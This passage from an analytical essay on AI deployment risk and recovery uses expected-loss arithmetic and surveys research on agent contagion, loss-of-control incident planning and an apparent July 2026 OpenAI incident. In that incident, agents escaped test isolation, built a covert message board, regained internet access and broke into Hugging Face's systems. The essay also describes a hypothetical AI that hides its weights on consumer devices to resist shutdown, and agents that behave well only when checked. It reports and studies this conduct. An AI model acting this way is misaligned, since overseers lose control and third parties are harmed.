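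The estimate is only right if r holds for real failures, and the drills cover only the failures somebody thought to stage. For example, a thief who has taken over a supplier's email account can cause the wrong payment and then answer the company's questions about it. If r is 0.9 for real failures, the expected loss is €100,900, about nine times the estimate.

Drills also have to test how fast a company responds. If a thief has a 50% chance of moving the money on in any given hour, a company that takes one hour to respond recovers half its stolen payments, and one that takes seven hours recovers fewer than 1 in 100.

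### Harm that recovery cannot reach

#### Irreversible harm

Some failures are irreversible, however fast the response. If 1 failure in 1,000 causes €10 million of irreversible harm, the 1,000 failures in the example will include one such failure on average. The expected loss is then about €10 million, and better recovery of ordinary payments barely reduces it.

Publishing a model's weights is a clear case of an irreversible decision. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that developers who release weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to closed models, but supporters of open models agree that developers lose this control and regard that as an advantage.

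For AI as a whole, the most important distinction is between a terrible disaster and a permanent one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count three outcomes as permanent: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. They point out that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of any of these. Anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and survival in scattered places would all fail. Anyone who relies on recovery must also explain why it would still be possible after prevention failed. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both, so a disaster that overwhelms prevention could also disable recovery.

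#### Failures that go unnoticed

People can only recover from a failure if they notice it. An invoice agent that slightly overpays a dishonest supplier every month might do so for years without anyone noticing. A gradual loss of human influence could also go unnoticed. If people hand over one decision after another and forget how to make them, there may never be a single incident that alerts them. Capable models may make failures even harder to notice by behaving well wherever they predict that someone will check.

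#### Failures that spread

A failure can also spread from one agent to others. Suppose each affected agent leads an average of R others to fail before somebody corrects it. If R is below 1, one initial failure affects an average of 1/(1 − R) agents, including the first, but if R is above 1, the failure can keep spreading until no unaffected agents remain. The speed of correction therefore matters a great deal when R is near 1. If an affected agent misleads one other agent per hour, correcting each after half an hour gives R = 0.5 and an average of two affected agents. Correcting each after two hours gives R = 2, and the tenth round of spread alone could add 1,024 agents.

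In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents continue harmful work that another agent has started, which is one condition for such an epidemic. They built 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a prohibited action. On normal tasks, agents took it 0–5% of the time. When the researchers inserted a record of harmful work already in progress and told the agent to continue, the rate rose to 40–95%. That was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they asked for the same harmful act directly.

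So an agent that rarely starts anything harmful may still readily join in harm that another agent started, and a low failure rate for agents tested one at a time is weak evidence that a group of them is safe. However, a modified model wrote the harmful records in this experiment, and Wu and colleagues did not observe a failure spreading by itself through several agents. The sample is also too small to establish that harm is rare on normal tasks, since even 20 runs without harm would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

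The other condition is a route from one agent to the next. Wu and colleagues studied how developers set up public tests of AI agents and found that separate software containers do not always isolate the agents inside them. In the default setup of one widely used tool, they passed messages between two containers that should have been isolated from each other. Turning off the receiving container's network access blocked the messages. This kind of fix lowers R without requiring more trustworthy agents.

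#### Systems that resist correction

The hardest case is a system that works against the people trying to correct it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that hides pieces of its weights on thousands of consumer devices, along with a small program that reads the news and reassembles the AI when the emergency seems to be over. Gruetzemacher concedes that the AI would need credentials for a huge number of devices and might run extremely slowly. Even so, drills with today's agents may reveal little about r for a more capable one, because r would depend not only on the responders, as it does in an ordinary accident, but also on how good the system is at defeating them.

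In all these cases r is close to zero, so the expected loss per use is close to p × D. The remaining options are to lower p, use the system less, limit what it can damage, or not deploy it. Limiting the damage is often the most practical because it doesn't require anyone to predict why the system will fail. If the bank caps the invoice agent's payments at €5,000 a day, the company can lose at most that much a day through the agent, even if the agent is hostile and nobody is watching. Nobody knows how to set such a limit for an agent with open-ended tasks.

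### Planning for a loss of control

Researchers have begun to plan for incidents much worse than a stolen payment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, define a loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher builds his plan on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Responders can prepare for incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly, but they can do nothing once it is impossible, so that work has to come earlier, in changes that would keep recovery possible.

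His plan treats accidents and hostile systems differently. For accidents in which many AI systems react to one another too quickly, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. They break the connection, give people time to investigate, and are easy to reset. Against a system that adapts to the response, he recommends increasingly drastic steps, each of which stays in force until responders have verified that the threat is gone. Responders would first isolate one system or data centre, then shut down cloud regions and parts of the network, and finally cut electricity.

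The last step could harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher suggests taking a step only when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the step itself would do. Responders also have to allow for false alarms. If q is the chance that the alarm is genuine, H the harm that the step would prevent and C the harm it would cause, the step is worthwhile when

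q × H > C.

Suppose shutting down a data centre would cost €10 million and, if the alarm is genuine, prevent €1 billion of harm. The shutdown is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being genuine. Suppose instead that shutting down a power grid would cost €500 billion and prevent €1 trillion of harm. The chance then has to be above 50%, and responders may not have time to become that sure.

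This inequality supports Gruetzemacher's recommendation to store food and medicine and build spare power capacity. These preparations lower C, so leaders can act on weaker evidence. He thinks they might also deter a hostile AI by making the threat to shut it down more credible. That is more speculative, since it assumes the AI would weigh risks much as a cautious human adversary would.

Gruetzemacher also proposes physical limits that an AI system could not get around, however intelligent it was. Robots could stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic authorisation from equipment under human control, and power stations could have manual shutdown controls that no computer can override. These measures would let people recover from some incidents that would otherwise be irreversible, though with serious losses. But he also wants experts to list every assumption that must hold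 for people to regain control, and that list has the same weakness as a certifier's model of the world, because a system could evade control through a single route the experts missed.

#### Detection comes first

Recovery is a chain. If responders detect a failure in time with probability a, contain it with probability b once they have detected it, and restore a safe state with probability c once they have contained it, then

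r = a × b × c.

If a is 0.5 and b and c are both 0.99, r is 0.49, and even perfect containment and restoration would raise it only to 0.5. Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves detection and verification out of his plan and calls this omission one of its most obvious limitations.

Restoration can also fail if responders reconnect a system before removing the cause. Gruetzemacher says they are then back where they were before containment. This happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

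### How OpenAI responded in July 2026

During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model drove most of the activity. The dates in that account and in OpenAI's technical report show how much the outcome depended on detection.

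| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace the activity to a test and advise that stopping it is not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff take the compromised software service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
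| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and rebuild the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19 July | Another alert leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |

Containment began 12 days after the agents regained internet access and 23 days after the alert on 27 June. The response on 5 July closed the routes staff knew about, but the people in charge did not understand that agents were communicating with one another. They restored the service without removing the cause, and the agents found new routes within days.

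After 20 July, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and delayed some of its training. Under its new rules, staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of the company detecting a problem, and the work will pause automatically if the problem remains unresolved, CyberScoop reports. This circuit breaker is a sensible response to what happened on 27 June, when people saw a warning and let the test continue. But the 30 minutes start only when monitoring detects a problem. In July that took 11 days, so the improvements to monitoring probably matter more than the deadline.

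### Is there evidence that recovery works?

One incident cannot establish a recovery rate, and there is little other evidence. *The International AI Safety Report* sorts measures for making society more resilient into four groups, which match the terms of the expected-loss model fairly well. The table's cyberattack examples come from Bengio and colleagues.

| Purpose | Against cyberattacks | For the invoice agent | Effect on expected loss |
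|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Require a second proof of identity at login | Check every account against the list | Lowers p |
| Absorb | Isolate infected systems while backups keep essential services running | Limit daily payments and let staff pay urgent bills by hand | Lowers D |
| Recover | Rebuild systems from offline backups | Recall the payment through the bank | Raises r or lowers d |
| Adapt | Report incidents so that others can learn from them | Change the approval procedure after a fraud | Lowers p and D in future |

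Bengio and colleagues find these efforts uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence that most of them work for AI. Their examples are precedents from other fields. Responses to ordinary cyberattacks are fairly mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is not. They also warn that recovery in one place can depend on recovery elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened quickly, but flights were delayed because road and rail problems kept airline employees from reaching work.

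The practical tools are also at an early stage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, calls for response plans tailored to developers, companies that deploy AI, and regulators. It also calls for exercises that simulate events such as the theft of a model, and for tools that automatically return a system to an earlier version known to be safe. Each of these could produce evidence about r. An exercise might measure how long a company takes to find and stop every copy of a misbehaving agent. Until people run such exercises often and publish the results, any figure for r in a serious AI incident is a guess.

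A weak recovery plan can do harm if people trust it. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, warn that work on alignment may create a false sense of security, so that people skip other precautions. The same could happen with recovery. If a company believes that r is 0.99 and therefore lets its agent make ten times as many payments, it expects its average loss to rise from about €11,000 to about €110,000. If r is really 0.9, the expected loss is about €1,009,000, slightly more than it would have been with the original number of payments and no recovery.

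### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources and reports that, by November 2026, many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

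Internal use does have advantages. Criminals can't simply sign up for the AI, far fewer people use it, and the company can switch it off and lock away the weights, as OpenAI did in July. In the mathematical model, there are fewer uses and r may be higher.

But the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that OpenAI had never intended to release. Anthropic and Meta also reported that models had escaped test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests.

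A model may also be more likely to misbehave inside the company, where it often runs without the public version's safeguards. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. If internal use is 1% of what public use would be, but each use is 100 times as likely to go wrong, the expected number of failures is the same.

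Each failure could also do more damage. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff heavily used an unreleased system known as "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and generating data. A misaligned model in that position could tamper with the company's monitoring or with the data used to train later models. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing, since they have no access to the model to test it.

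Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. That is a good argument for applying the same safety case to internal use as to a release. It also means that a company has to face the harder question of whether to train a model it could neither certify nor reliably recover from.

### Opposite policies from the same premise

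#### Don't build what nobody can certify

Cohen and colleagues would ban sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Their best argument is that neither term in the model is reassuring for such an agent. Tests can't put a useful limit on p because they are either dangerous or uninformative. The agent has a reason to prevent people from correcting it, so r may be near zero, and D could include the end of human control. That leaves only exposure to reduce. Controls on resources would also cover models used internally, which a ban on release would miss.

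The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, goes further, saying in a passage Großmann quotes that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until researchers have solved the alignment problem. The institute considers human extinction a real possibility. If it is right, a society that tries to learn from its mistakes may not survive the first large one.

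#### Deploy in reversible steps

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for relying more on resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear, than on anticipation, which tries to predict and prevent them. He argued that people are bad at predicting which dangers will materialise, so a society that tries to prevent them all wastes resources on many that never do. Wealth, knowledge and flexible organisations help with dangers that nobody foresaw. If people may not try anything until it is proved safe, they also never make the small mistakes that would teach them how to make it safer. Wildavsky still favoured anticipation for well-understood, predictable dangers.

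The arithmetic supports his view when mistakes are small and visible. Suppose the invoice agent fails once in 10,000 payments. If the company starts with 30,000 real payments, it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and its expected loss is about €3,000 even if it recovers none of the money. It can then stop and repair the agent instead of losing €1,000,000 over 10 million payments. Real payments also come from the deployment distribution, which tests can only imitate.

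Recovery works only if the people who decide on the next step are willing to go back. Guest and colleagues recommend keeping the ability to change or withdraw a deployment if serious alignment problems emerge. They also describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from it but not safe enough to benefit society. For example, suppose each use earns the developer €0.02 and fails with probability p, and each failure costs €1,000, of which the developer pays a tenth. Deployment is then profitable when p is below 1 in 5,000, but if the €0.02 is the only benefit, society gains only when p is below 1 in 50,000. A modest improvement in alignment that brings p between those rates can do harm by making a bad deployment profitable. Making developers liable for the whole loss would prevent this, provided that they could afford to pay.

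#### Combine the two

Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, but they treat resilience as an extra layer of defence alongside technical safeguards. The case for combining them is strong when nobody knows which layer will fail. Großmann reaches a similar position because he claims that no one can guarantee alignment in open-ended conditions. He wants continuous monitoring, repeated decisions about which uses to restrict, and clear responsibility for whoever deploys an agent. He warns that waiting for a solution to alignment, which may never come, could delay measures that society already needs.

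Combining prevention and recovery can still be a bad policy if it becomes an excuse to deploy every system with a few precautions. An untested recovery plan does not make a system acceptable if r is near zero and no one can bound p.

### What the disagreement depends on

The institute and Großmann both deny that anyone can now guarantee alignment, but the institute concludes that development must stop, while Großmann concludes that society must adapt. The premise alone supports neither policy, and much of the dispute is about what waiting would achieve.

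Let q₀ be the chance of an irreversible disaster if developers go ahead now, q₁ the chance if they wait, K the loss from the disaster and c the benefits lost by waiting. Waiting is better when

(q₀ − q₁) × K > c.

If the disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as a year's delay, a one-year wait is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. A large K therefore makes a strong case for waiting, but only if waiting lowers the risk. It might do so by giving researchers time to solve alignment or governments time to build defences, but it might not if the problem has no solution or if one company waits while its competitors carry on. Nobody can measure q₀ or q₁ by repeated trials, so people who agree on every theorem about verification can still reasonably disagree about whether waiting lowers the risk.

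They also disagree about whether small failures will come before large ones. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot", and it led to better safeguards, which is how Wildavsky's approach is supposed to work. But the June alert was also a warning, and the test continued. Cohen's argument implies that the most dangerous agents would give no warning, because they would behave well until they could no longer be stopped.

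These premises can be true of some systems and false of others. It is consistent to rely on recovery for a narrow invoice agent that can lose at most €5,000 in a day, and to oppose building a long-term planner that might disable its own off switch.

Some preparations are worthwhile on either view. A government would need to know where the large computing clusters are and how their owners use them, whether it wanted to enforce a ban or stop a system that had escaped. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists tracking the location and use of AI chips among the measures that would help in an emergency, and notes that shutting systems down is relatively straightforward while they are confined to data centres. Once copies are running on untracked hardware, it is much harder to enforce a ban or to recover.
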